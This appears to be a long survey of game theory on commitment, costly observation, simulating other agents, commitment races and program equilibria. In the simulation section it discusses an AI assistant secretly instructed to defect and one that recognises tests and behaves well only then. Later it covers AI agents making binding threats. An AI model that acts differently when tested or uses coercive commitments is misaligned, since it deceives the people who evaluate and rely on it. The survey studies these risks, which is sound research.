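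The careless equilibrium remains, and in a third equilibrium the restaurant cooks carefully only 1% of the time and earns 1.01. Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of how players select among equilibria, under which they select the one that pays the restaurant 1.99. For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that for almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives when observation is a little noisy.

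People don't seem to behave as Bagwell's argument predicts. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment in which people played four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a signal of different quality, and finds no support for the prediction among experienced players. This isn't surprising, because Bagwell's customer ignores a signal that is right 99% of the time only because they are completely certain what the restaurant will do, and few real customers are that certain.

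### Paying to look

Now suppose the view is perfect but looking takes some effort, such as walking round to the kitchen. Vardy (2004) examined games of this kind in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*. If the customer is sure of careful cooking, looking can't change their order, so they don't look. But if they don't look, the restaurant cooks carelessly. The customer therefore can't be sure of careful cooking, even when looking takes very little effort.

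Randomising can help here too. Suppose a wrong order lowers the customer's payoff by 1 and looking lowers it by 0.05. If the restaurant is careless 5% of the time, looking prevents just enough wrong orders to offset that 0.05. The customer does equally well either way, and can then look half the time and order a meal without looking the other half. Careful cooking earns the restaurant 2. Careless cooking earns it 1 if the customer looks and 3 if not, which also averages 2. The restaurant keeps the full benefit of moving first. If looking lowered the customer's payoff by only 0.01, the restaurant would be careless 1% of the time, but the customer would still look half the time because the restaurant's payoffs would be the same.

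This works only if the leader is willing to randomise, and in many standard games it isn't. In the production game from the experiments with learning programs, two firms that can't see each other's output each make 36 units and earn 1,296. A leader whose rival sees its output first earns 1,458. If the rival must pay to look, the leader still has a single most profitable quantity however often the rival looks, and the rival can work out that quantity without looking. So the rival never pays, however small the fee, and both firms make 36. The leader loses its extra 162, so it would gain by paying the rival to look.

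Morgan and Vardy (2013) proved that commitment is fragile in this way in several standard models of competition between firms. They also found that it regains its value if players are slightly imperfect, choosing better options more often than worse ones. Such a follower sometimes looks even when looking isn't quite worthwhile, which gives the leader a reason to act as if someone is watching.

Whether a follower will pay to observe a leader also depends on what it can see. If the leader's effort is easy to predict but its results depend partly on luck, the follower may be willing to pay to see the results even though it wouldn't pay to see the effort. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) let the follower choose how precise a signal to buy. This game always has a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment, and in that equilibrium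 the leader earns more than in the standard contest, where the follower sees the leader's move for free.

### Customers who buy the record

The limit on how often customers can distrust a careful restaurant applies when they see its whole record. In Liu's *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (2011), each customer buys once and must pay to see how a firm treated earlier customers. Only the firm knows whether it is a good type or an opportunist.

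The result is the same kind of cycle that can occur when customers see only a recent record, but here the customers decide how far back to look. If no customer looks back further than three nights, an opportunistic restaurant that has been careful for the last three looks the same to them as one that has never lapsed. Liu found that opportunistic firms build their reputation until they reach this point, exploit it and then rebuild it.

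An earlier version of *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* shows that every equilibrium has this cycle in a wide class of reputation games and under several ways of charging for information. The lapses also give customers a reason to pay for the record. If opportunists never lapsed, nobody would pay for it, and an opportunist could then lapse undetected.

A firm like this benefits from working on its image only to the extent that customers will pay to see its record. If no customer checks more than the last three nights, a fourth careful night in a row adds nothing to a restaurant's reputation. If the restaurant published its full record for free, customers could also see older lapses, which would help a good restaurant but hurt an opportunistic one.

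### Simulating another player

An observer may be able to run a copy of an agent to see what it will do, instead of checking what it has done. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to do this. They had AI agents in mind, since a program's source code can make its actions predictable.

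In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has told it to defect, it takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect and keeps her money in the bank, so neither gains anything.

Now suppose Bobble shares enough code for Alice to test the assistant for $7,000, and the assistant can't tell a test from the real thing. In one equilibrium, Bobble tells it to defect 7% of the time. Trusting it without a test would then lose Alice $7,000 on average, the same as the price of testing. She tests five times out of six and otherwise trusts the assistant without testing it. Defecting earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, which is also what it earns by cooperating. Alice gains $16,250 on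 average.

A cheaper test makes Bobble defect less often but doesn't make Alice test more often. If the test cost $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time and Alice would gain $23,750, but she would still test five times out of six because she must test that often to keep Bobble indifferent. If it cost more than $20,000, testing would use up everything she stood to gain. Even at $7,000, the equilibrium without trust remains possible. If Alice thinks Bobble will defect at least 72% of the time, neither testing nor blind trust is worthwhile, so she walks away.

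Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can help both players when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. This means that both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player openly committed to its best action. If simulating also reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, and the simulator never has two best responses that give the other player different payoffs, there is a new equilibrium that is better for both players than any of the old ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it.

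Simulation can also harm both players when their cooperation depends on privacy. For example, suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One would keep their share in an account with a four-letter password. The other could steal it by guessing the password, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to jail, so it isn't worth trying. If the second person could easily simulate the first choosing a password, theft would be worthwhile. The first person would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so neither would earn the 100.

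In zero-sum games, simulation can only help the simulator and hurt the player it simulates. Kovařík and colleagues also give a game in which both players do best when simulating deducts a moderate amount from the simulator's payoff. Without simulation, the simulator would opt out because the deal would be unfair to them, and with constant simulation the other player would opt out for the same reason. They show that determining whether simulation makes both players better off is computationally hard in general. It is much easier if the deduction is small and no two payoffs coincide, because a computer can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

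These results assume that simulation is perfectly accurate and predicts even the outcome of a random choice. They also assume that only one player can simulate, unlike the literature on programs that read each other. Bobble might supply fake code, or change the assistant after the test. The assistant might also recognise a test and behave well only then. In the example, if it could do this in more than one test in six, defecting would earn Bobble more than $25,000 on average even if Alice tested every time, and the equilibrium with trust would no longer hold.

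### Cooperating without looking

Observers can also watch how an agent decides. Someone who asks a colleague to proofread a paper may be less glad to hear "yes" if the colleague first asks "how many pages is it?" The question is a sensible way to gather information, but it suggests that the colleague would refuse if the paper were long enough.

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models this with the envelope game. In each round, a helper receives a sealed envelope containing the amount they would gain by letting their partner down. The helper decides whether to open it, then whether to help. The partner sees both decisions, then chooses whether to continue the relationship.

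Suppose helping earns the helper 1 a round, while letting the partner down earns 2 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. If the partner stays, there is another round with probability 0.8, so steady cooperation earns the helper an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The partner gains 1 from each round of help and loses 3 when the helper lets them down.

If the partner leaves as soon as the helper opens an envelope, the helper should leave it sealed. A helper who opens it loses the partner anyway, so they may as well take what is on offer, which averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. Letting the partner down without looking earns the same. Both earn less than the 5 from cooperating without looking, which is therefore an equilibrium.

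If the partner doesn't mind the helper looking and leaves only when let down, cooperation fails. The helper opens every envelope and takes the 10 whenever there is one, because 10 is more than the 5 from continuing to help. A partner who stayed with such a helper would average 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 a round, so the partner does better by leaving at once.

In general, let a be the helper's payoff from helping, w the chance of another round, p the chance of a small temptation, and c_l and c_h the small and large temptations. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

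a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h,

while cooperating after looking requires

a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h.

A helper who looks has to resist the largest temptation, while one who doesn't look has to resist only the average. With the payoffs above, this difference matters when the chance of another round is between about 77% and 90%. Below that range, cooperation is unstable whether or not the helper looks. Above it, the relationship is worth more than even the largest temptation, so the partner needn't worry about a helper who looks. The partner also wouldn't need to worry if they lost only 1 when let down, because they would still gain 0.4 a round on average by staying with a helper who occasionally took the 10.

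Opening the envelope takes no effort in this model, and a helper who could do it secretly would gain by helping when the temptation was small and taking the 10 when it came. They would average about 8.4 over the relationship instead of 5. The model therefore depends on the partner being able to tell whether the helper has looked. Hoffman and colleagues argue that this is often realistic, because the questions people ask and the time they take reveal it. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's results support the point about time, since choices that required more steps of reasoning took longer.

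The helper also needs enough partners who object to looking. Suppose some partners leave when the helper looks, and the rest leave only when let down. If the helper can't tell which kind of partner they have, leaving the envelope sealed is best only if at least 72% of partners object to looking. But if no helper ever looks, both kinds do equally well, so nothing keeps the objectors common. Hoffman and colleagues reply that if helpers have even a small chance of looking, partners do better by paying attention to whether they look.

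They also simulated large populations, starting from thousands of random mixtures of strategies and letting successful ones spread. The populations settled on cooperation without looking, cooperation that included some helpers who looked, or defection. Each outcome was stable under the same conditions as in the equilibrium analysis. People could therefore, without working out why, come to distrust those who look. A helper who simply feels that looking is wrong saves the effort of weighing each temptation and also gains the partner's trust.

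Hoffman and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people admire principled politicians and dislike friends who keep track of favours. They add that people do want politicians to calculate some things, such as how many people might die in an invasion, but not how the invasion will affect the next election. Only calculating personal gain signals that someone might betray others when the gain is large enough.

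### Experiments on uncalculating help

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In the first stage of each, one person decided whether to pay to help somebody else. In the second stage, an observer decided how much money to entrust to the first person. The experimenters tripled the money, and the first person chose how much to give back. One experiment recorded whether the first person checked the exact cost of helping before deciding whether to help, and the other recorded how long the first person thought about the decision.

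People were more likely to help without calculating when observers could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more, and these helpers were more trustworthy. The first result matters most for the signalling explanation, because if people skipped the calculation only to save effort, it shouldn't matter whether others could see how they decided.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one central result from each of 26 online experiments, including Jordan and colleagues'. They found no statistically significant effect for that result, even with 1,826 observations compared with the original 735. Across the 12 replications that failed, the average effect was no more than about 5% of the original. They didn't retest Jordan and colleagues' other results, so the failure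 doesn't settle whether those hold.

In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) ran a larger study with five experiments, each with 1,306 pairs of people. In the experiment closest to the original, helpers started with 10 pence. They knew helping would take between nothing and all of it, and could check the exact amount, which was always 5 pence. Engeler and Raihani again found that helping without checking signalled trustworthiness, but they found mixed evidence that observers trusted helpers more if they hadn't checked.

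They also tested whether the same holds for people who pay to punish a cheat, and it didn't. But among people who chose not to punish, those who hadn't checked the cost were more trustworthy than those who had. Engeler and Raihani had expected this, because someone who declines to punish without checking the cost may not want to hurt anyone. Other experiments let people check how much their action would affect the other person, rather than the cost to themselves. If Hoffman and colleagues are right about what people want from politicians, observers should welcome this kind of calculation before a punishment, but the results for punishment were inconclusive.

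The mixed evidence about observers matters because a helper in the envelope game has a reason to leave the envelope sealed only if most partners object to looking. But these experiments don't test the model where it predicts the strongest effect. Partners in the envelope game distrust a helper who looks because the temptation is occasionally large enough to end a valuable relationship. In Engeler and Raihani's experiment, the most a helper could save by refusing was 10 pence, and the two people interacted only once more.

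## When knowing more about others weakens an agent

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or to dare the other by driving straight on. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they crash and each gets 0.

When neither driver can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each dares half the time. Both actions then earn 2 on average, and the drivers crash one time in four. Now suppose one driver can predict the other perfectly and always plays the best response, and the other driver knows this. The other driver dares and gets 4, while the predictor swerves and gets 1. The predictor should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1 to get rid of this ability.

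The predictor loses only because the other driver knows about the predictions. If the other driver didn't know and kept daring half the time, the predictor would always do the opposite and average 2.5. Even imperfect predictions can be a weakness. If they are right 60% of the time and the predictor always acts on them, the other driver still does better by daring, which averages 2.4, than by swerving, which averages 1.8. Giving up some payoff to simulate another player could help both players when lack of trust was the only obstacle, but in Chicken the players disagree about who should give way.

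Thomas Schelling discussed the strategic use of ignorance in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat can't influence someone who never receives it, so a person may gain by being unable to receive threats, as long as others know this. For example, a driver in Chicken could put on a blindfold. If the blindfolded driver dares half the time, the other driver's average payoff is 2 whether they dare or swerve. The other driver gains nothing by throwing their steering wheel out of the window to prove that they will dare, because the blindfolded driver can't see it.

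### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents can end up committing before they have thought enough, because whoever commits first has an advantage. The argument is about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards", because they make threats they expect to work and give in to threats they believe.

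Agents learn about each other gradually and make choices along the way. Which agent effectively moves first depends on the order of their reasoning rather than on when they act. Suppose that by Monday a firm's rival has worked out what bargaining position the firm will take and planned around it. On Friday, the firm fixes that position without thinking about the rival. The firm has in effect moved first, although it acted four days later.

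A commitment has no effect on an agent that never learns of it, so agents might escape the race to commit first by refusing to observe each other's commitments. But if two drivers both do this, they are back in the original game, where they crash one time in four.

The next step in the argument is that an agent gives way once it learns of a commitment. A driver who sees that the other can no longer steer will swerve, because swerving earns 1 and crashing earns 0. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a sensible agent wouldn't reward such a commitment. In his example, someone demands $6 of a $10 pot when a fair share is $5. The agent agrees with a probability just under 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. In Chicken, an agent with the same policy would swerve just under three quarters of the time against a driver who has committed to daring. That driver would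 average just under 3, slightly less than if both had swerved.

This works only if the other side expects it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's research plan, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) answers a similar proposal by noting that the other agent may have committed while expecting a different policy. With the payoffs above, even a small chance of meeting a driver who always gives way makes committing worthwhile. A harsher policy deters more drivers. If the agent swerves only half the time against a committed driver, committing is worthwhile only for someone who sees more than a 50% chance of meeting a driver who always gives way. But the agent then averages 0.5 against anyone it fails to deter, instead of the 1 it would have earned by giving way.

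If most agents give way, each gains by committing before it learns what the others have done. Suppose each driver first decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to throw out their steering wheel. If only one does, the other sees this and swerves, getting 1 while the committed driver gets 4. If both keep their wheels, they play the original game and average 2. A driver then gains by throwing out the wheel if they think the other is less than two thirds likely to do the same. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each throws out the wheel two thirds of the time and averages 1.33. They crash in about 47% of games, up from 25% when neither could commit.

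Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent may not foresee such a disaster in time to choose a better commitment. Agents benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing early, when it may not yet be wise enough to see the problem. Some object that people seldom make devastating threats or carry them out. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system could change its own code, and that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among people, especially where no authority can stop them. Kokotajlo hopes that an agent that falls for "commit before it's too late" would also fall for many other bad arguments and be too incompetent to do much harm, but wouldn't count on it, and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

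Finally, hasty commitments can be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

For example, suppose two farmers must divide 100 acres. The first can farm all of it, the second can farm only 60 acres, and every acre is worth the same to both. The Nash solution gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 62.5 acres to the first farmer and 37.5 to the second. If each farmer has committed to the solution that favours them, their demands add up to 112.5 acres. Each then sees the other as a bully and fights, although both only wanted what they thought was fair.

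### Deciding before learning

Some decision theorists hope that a better way of making decisions would remove the need to race. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. In the standard example, someone who can predict what the agent would do tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads has no reason to pay, so it never gets the $1,000. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss, the policy of paying was worth $450 on average.

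An updateless agent doesn't need to bind itself in advance, because it already does what it would have committed to do. In Chicken, it can predict the other driver's move without necessarily giving way, so predicting is no longer automatically a weakness.

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness doesn't remove the problem, because an agent still has to choose which information to respond to. Responding lets it avoid a crash, but also lets others exploit it. Suppose a driver expects a payoff of 1 from responding to whatever the other driver has committed to. Always daring looks better if the driver initially thinks the other is more than 25% likely to swerve. If two updateless drivers both think this, they will crash, even if each can see before the crash that the other won't swerve.

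The drivers could think for longer before settling on a policy, but each might then work out what the other has committed to. A driver who gives way as a result loses the advantage of being updateless. Soto found no general rule for telling which information is safe to respond to. It depends on an agent's initial beliefs, and agents whose initial beliefs differ may choose policies that clash.

Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can always react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self must choose those reactions while knowing very little. Another suggestion is that agents should be updateless about what they observe but respond to anything they calculate, so that thinking longer never hurts them. Such an agent could still lose to one that fixed its policy before doing the calculation.

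Yudkowsky also expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find policies that give nobody a reason to exploit anyone. Soto is less confident, because greater intelligence also helps agents find new ways to take advantage of each other. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of oneself. Soto accepts that practical solutions may work well for the beliefs agents actually have, so he and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what those beliefs will be.

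### Programs that read each other

Commitments can also make cooperation possible if each agent can read the other's commitment before acting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls these open-source games. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player can gain by submitting a different program.

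In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects, they each get 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most −3, so the two identical programs form a program equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

Comparing two texts takes very little computation, but cooperation fails if the texts differ at all. Two players with the same intentions would defect against each other if one added a comment to the code or wrote it in another programming language. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) avoids this with a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot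 cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs find a proof that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate, if k is large enough. One might expect both searches to fail, because each program seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

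The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself. The original theorem allows proofs of any length, so Critch had to prove a version for proofs of limited length. The argument uses a sentence L that means "if L has a short proof, then FairBot cooperates with its copy". It goes like this:

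1. Suppose L has a short proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. Together with L, this gives a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, still within k characters. FairBot would find this proof and cooperate.
3. So if L has a short proof, FairBot cooperates. That is exactly what L means, so the system has now proved L.
4. This proof of L is itself short, because its length grows only with the number of digits in k. FairBot therefore does cooperate.

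Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs. They also cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof and searches for longer proofs when the other program is longer. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect, so nobody can exploit it.

The search would take far too much computation, because 50 symbols can form nearly 10^170 different texts of 100 characters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore works out what such programs would do without running them, and checks the results with the proof-checking software Lean. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more practical approach, in which language models interpret the opponent's code and no formal proof is needed.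 But a language model can misread code, so an agent that relies on one loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

A program's default action also affects its payoff. Duclaux and colleagues paired FairBot with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof that one program is looking for into an equally long proof that the other is looking for, so both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which is impossible. So both fail, and FairBot defects while its mirror image cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

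### How much the programs have to see

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that can read only part of each other's code. If each player can change what its program does without changing the part the other program reads, the possible outcomes without randomisation are the same as in the original game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reading part of the other's code is therefore useless if that part doesn't limit how the program can behave.

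In one set of simulations, eight programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma with incomplete information about each other. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. Transparency was the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. When programs required 80% confidence and got information about each other's behaviour, full cooperation was impossible at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 it became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed a transparency of only 0.14, while those that required certainty needed complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about what FairBot can prove. Some programs cooperate only when their own search fails, and nobody knows whether FairBot could prove this failure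 within its limit.

Even complete transparency doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Always defecting remains an equilibrium, as do some very unequal outcomes. One player could submit a program that cooperates only 30% of the time, requires the other to cooperate every time, and punishes any departure by defecting. The players would average 4.4 and −2.6, the same as under extortion between learning agents. The other player would accept this because −2.6 is better than the −3 from mutual defection. Players who choose their programs separately can therefore still race to make the most demanding offer.

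### Making clashes less harmful

Agents could also attach conditions to their commitments. The farmer who wants 62.5 acres could add "unless the other farmer has already committed to taking 50". Checking such a simple condition takes little computation, as long as the other farmer's commitment is visible. But if both farmers add an exception for the other's idea of fairness, one takes 50 acres and the other takes 37.5, which leaves 12.5 acres unused. If neither does, they fight. Each would like the other to make the exception, so they face a new version of the same problem. Thinking of suitable exceptions also takes time, during which an agent may learn of a commitment it would rather not have known about.

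DiGiovanni defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. It doesn't require the farmers to agree on what is fair. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea goes back to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld on what Tobias Baumann later called surrogate goals.

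Suppose a gang threatens to burn down a shop unless the owner pays. The owner could commit to treating a threat against the shop's sign exactly like a threat against the shop. If breaking a sign is easier and less risky for the gang than arson, the gang does better to threaten the sign. It gets paid as often as before, and when the owner refuses, the owner loses only a sign. If the gang can't verify that the owner will pay as often to protect the sign, it will go back to threatening the shop.

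Another method is renegotiation. Each agent keeps its original strategy but adds a clause for cases where that strategy would lead to conflict. If the other agent has one too, each proposes an outcome that is better for both, and they accept it if their proposals match. DiGiovanni describes a version that leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. The farmers would then get at least 50 and 37.5 acres, and would only have to agree on the remaining 12.5.

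Making conflict less harmful can also encourage agents to demand more. Suppose the drivers in Chicken agree that whenever both dare, they will stop in time and get 1 each, the same as for giving way. If they still dared half the time, their average would rise from 2 to 2.25. But daring now never earns less than swerving and sometimes earns more, so both dare every time and get 1. If they instead agree to toss a coin to decide who gives way, they also dare every time, but average 2.5. Such an agreement is guaranteed to help only if the agents don't change their original strategies in response to it. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to accept one only from others who don't demand more because of it. How to define this condition precisely is still an open question.

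DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so an agent that commits too early could lose this option. Finding a safe Pareto improvement can also take a lot of computation. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) found efficient methods for telling whether one exists in some cases, but showed that other cases are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large examples quickly.

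Another proposal is a protocol that orders commitments by when they were registered. Agents register their commitments in a shared system that records the time of each. A commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, say a minute, during which its owner submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw it. The decision can depend on what happens to commitments others registered earlier, but not on later ones.

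Suppose Ann registers a commitment to dare, and Ben does the same a second later. Ben can submit "if Ann confirms, I withdraw", but Ann isn't allowed to make her decision depend on his. Ann confirms, so Ben withdraws and swerves. She gets 4 and he gets 1, instead of both crashing. To stop Ann and Ben from racing to announce their final decisions, the protocol lets anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment.

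The protocol takes almost no computation, and agents don't have to read each other's code. But they need a record of times that everyone trusts, and binding commitments must be harder to make outside the system. Ben could also confirm his commitment unconditionally, hoping to frighten Ann into withdrawing hers. And the system can only record when an agent registers a commitment, so if Ben decided to dare before he thought about Ann at all, and Ann can work this out, registering first won't help her.

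## Planning for payoff, information and influence together

Even when an agent can't bind itself in advance or read another agent's code, each of its ordinary moves brings an immediate payoff, may reveal something about the other agent, and may change what that agent expects. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, showed how to weigh these three effects in one calculation, which they call an interactive POMDP.

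A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of planning for an agent that can't see everything about its situation. The agent holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and updates it after every observation. In an interactive POMDP, the belief also covers possible models of another agent. Some models are simple rules, such as "choose every action equally often". Others describe an agent with its own goals and beliefs, which can include beliefs about the planning agent.

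Let b(s, m) be the planner's probability that the world is in state s and that m is the right model of the other agent. The planner takes action a and observes o. Meanwhile the other agent takes an action c and observes y, neither of which the planner sees directly. The planner's new belief is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · P(c | m) · T(s′ | s, a, c) · O(o | s′, a, c) · Y(y | s′, a, c) · [m → m′],

where the sum runs over every s, m, c and y. From left to right, the planner works out what the other agent would do under each model, how the two actions would change the world, and how well the result fits its own observation. It then works out what the other agent probably saw. The last factor is 1 if doing c and seeing y would turn m into m′, and 0 otherwise.

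The value of a belief is

U(b) = max over a of { R(b, a) + δ Σ P(o | a, b) · U(b′) },

where R(b, a) is the immediate payoff the planner expects, δ discounts later payoffs, and the sum runs over what the planner might observe. The first term is the payoff. The second includes the value of information, because the planner can choose differently after different observations. It also includes influence, because a affects what the other agent sees, and therefore what it believes and does later. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that this is the only route to influence, since no agent can reach into another's mind and change it.

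### The concert example again

Suppose two players play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes. In each round, the row player gets 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. The column player starts with B and is equally likely to be a switcher, who changes to A after seeing the row player choose A once, or a stubborn player, who never changes.

Choosing A in the first round earns nothing, which is 1 less than B would earn. The row player also learns nothing about its partner's type, because both types choose B in that round. The only benefit is that a switcher will then change to A. In the second round, A earns 2 if the partner has switched and nothing otherwise, an average of 1, and the row player finds out which type it faces. The last eight rounds then earn 16 with a switcher and 8 with a stubborn partner, to whom the row player gives way. Insisting on A for two rounds and then adapting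 therefore earns 18 or 8, an average of 13, compared with 10 for giving way at once.

Neither influence nor information alone would be enough. A row player who influenced the partner but couldn't adapt would earn either 18 or 0 by insisting, an average of 9. A row player who could adapt but couldn't influence the partner would do best to give way and earn 10.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi worked through a different game, in which one of two doors hides a prize worth 10 and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. Listening for the tiger's growl lowers the payoff by 1, and the growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl, opening the other door loses 6.5 on average. After two growls from the same side, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door gains 6.7 on average. But if a second player opens either door between the two growls, the game places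 the tiger at random again, and the first growl no longer helps locate it.

An agent that treats the second player as background noise assumes a 20% chance of this in every round. In one case, an agent that models the second player's beliefs can work out that the player will listen with probability 97%, so it can rely on the earlier growl. Modelling the second player added no expected reward with one round to go, some with two rounds and more with three. Each planner calculates expected reward under its own assumptions, so part of the difference comes from the noise model's lower estimates rather than from better decisions.

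### Choosing what to leave out

The planner has to solve the other agent's problem under every model it considers before it can solve its own, and each of those models may contain further models. With l levels and at most M models at each level, the work is on the order of solving M^l ordinary POMDPs, so ten models and three levels make 1,000 POMDPs. Each is already hard, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP that has no final round. If the nesting has no limit, the planner can only approach the answer.

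According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), the memory and updating a planner needs grow exponentially with the number of agents, and an earlier approximation handled five agents in total when the problem had no structure to exploit. One useful structure is anonymity, where only the number of agents taking each action matters. Ten other agents with three actions each can act in 59,049 combinations, but these produce only 66 different sets of counts.

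Choosing an approximation is therefore also a way of dividing effort. A planner can spend its budget on more levels, more models or more rounds ahead. Some shortcuts remove a whole part of the calculation, as when treating the other agent as noise leaves out the planner's influence on that agent. In the concert example, a row player who did this would see a partner who always chooses B, and would give way.

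Another shortcut removes the value of information. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, assume that depths of reasoning in a population follow a Poisson distribution, and solve one planning problem per level, so the number of problems grows in proportion to depth. Updating the estimated average depth takes a single division. For example, if the planner starts with an estimate of 1.5 that counts as two observations, and sees the other agent act at levels 2, 2 and 3, the new estimate is (3 + 7)/(2 + 3) = 2.

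To keep the rest computable when the other agent's level is uncertain, Zhu and colleagues score each action by its value against each level, weighted by how likely that level is. This assumes that the planner will learn the other's level straight after its move, whatever move it makes, so an action doesn't score higher for revealing the level. With the two types of concert partner, insisting first scores 18 against a switcher and 9 against a stubborn partner. Giving way first scores 17 and 10, because the row player could still insist from the second round. The two options therefore tie at an average of 13.5. A row player who breaks the tie by giving way faces another tie in the next round, and ends up with 10 instead of 13. Zhu and colleagues left experiments for later, so it isn't clear how often this matters in practice.

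Random sampling still accounts for payoff, information and influence, but estimates each less accurately. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) takes this approach, and *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) uses a related method to estimate how far ahead people plan when they interact.

### Acting for an audience

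An observer-aware planner saves effort by assuming that the other agent only watches. It still models what the observer believes, but it doesn't have to predict a sequence of moves and replies.

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, sorted out the terms researchers use for such behaviour. Legible behaviour makes it easier to tell which goal an agent is pursuing. Explicable behaviour is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Predictable behaviour makes it easy to guess the rest of the plan. Obfuscation hides the goal. Explicable behaviour isn't always predictable. If two routes to a known goal are equally short, both are explicable, but an observer can't predict which one the agent will take. Behaviour can also become predictable without being explicable, as when an unexpected first step leaves only one way to continue.

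The planner usually maximises its task payoff plus a weight w times some measure of the observer's belief. Suppose a robot is carrying a tray to one of two tables. If it takes the direct route, a waiter watching it stays 50% sure of the destination until the end. A route two metres longer makes the waiter 90% sure from the start. If each metre lowers the robot's payoff by 1, the longer route is worthwhile when 0.4w is greater than 2, which means w must be above 5.

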